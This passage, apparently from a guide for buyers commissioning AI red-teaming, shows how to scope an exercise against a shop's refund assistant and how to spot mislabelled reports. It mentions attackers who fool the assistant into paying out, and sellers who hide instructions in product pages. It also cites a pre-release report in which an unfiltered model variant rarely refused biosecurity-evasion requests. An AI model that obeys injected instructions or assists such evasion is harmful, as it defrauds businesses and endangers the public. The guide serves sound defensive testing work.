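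The assistant can't pay more than $100 without human approval, so the testers need at least six successful thefts to exceed the $500 limit, unless they also fool a member of staff. A single theft will postpone the launch only if the fraud desk misses it, but the engineers have to fix the weakness either way.

If the shop also worries about a seller who hides instructions in a product page, it needs a second scope statement, because that adversary has a different goal, uses a different route and can wait for weeks. Adding "and other attackers" to the first statement would leave the testers to decide how to divide their 40 hours.

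The same buyer would describe the other three pieces of work in a line each:

- Evaluation: run 520 refund requests with known right answers on the launch version, and report the share it decides correctly, separately for honest and dishonest claims.
- Audit: have an independent auditor sample the first three months' refunds and conclude whether a person approved every one over $100 and the fraud desk reviewed every alert within a day.
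- Impact assessment: before the shop commits itself to launching, forecast which customers may lose refunds they are owed, starting with those who write poor English, and decide whether to launch the assistant, change it or drop it.

### Signs of a mislabelled exercise

Buyers often see only the finished report, when it is too late to write a scope statement. The most reliable sign of a mislabelled exercise is a report that describes the testers in detail but not the adversary. A buyer who reads that the testers were "fifty specialists in law, medicine and security" still doesn't know what kind of attacker they were meant to represent.

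A large, exact number of prompts in the headline is another warning sign, because it usually means the testers ran through a prepared list. The buyer should look for a passage in which the testers changed their approach after something failed. If the report contains no such passage, and the supplier can't provide one from its records, the work was probably a benchmark. A program can adapt too, so the absence of human testers doesn't show whether the work was a benchmark.

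Missing examples are weaker evidence, because organisers have good reason to keep the most sensitive ones private. But a buyer should be able to see at least one attack from start to finish under a confidentiality agreement.

The most serious sign is a pass mark offered as proof of safety. None of the four activities can justify the inference "The assistant resisted 99 percent of attacks and is therefore safe". Careful developers limit their claims to what they looked for. Anthropic wrote of Fable 5.1 that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", which leaves open the possibility that one exists. It also called one of its manipulation tests inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

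A report should also state which version of the model the testers had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why. On 26 October, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received several variants of the same model with different safeguards. One early variant, with the filters around the model switched off, rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A report that mentioned only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have led readers to think that the model rarely refused such requests or that it always did, depending on which variant was tested.

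SecureBio used a benchmark to find this fault and called its work an assessment. A fixed list of requests can therefore expose a serious weakness, and a supplier who has run one doesn't need to call it red teaming. A buyer who finds a test mislabelled should keep the findings, correct the label and work out which test is still missing.

Red teaming can also appear under another name. OpenAI's October card describes its adaptive attackers under the heading "Multiturn Jailbreak Evaluations", so a buyer who searched the headings for "red teaming" could miss the section that best fits the term.
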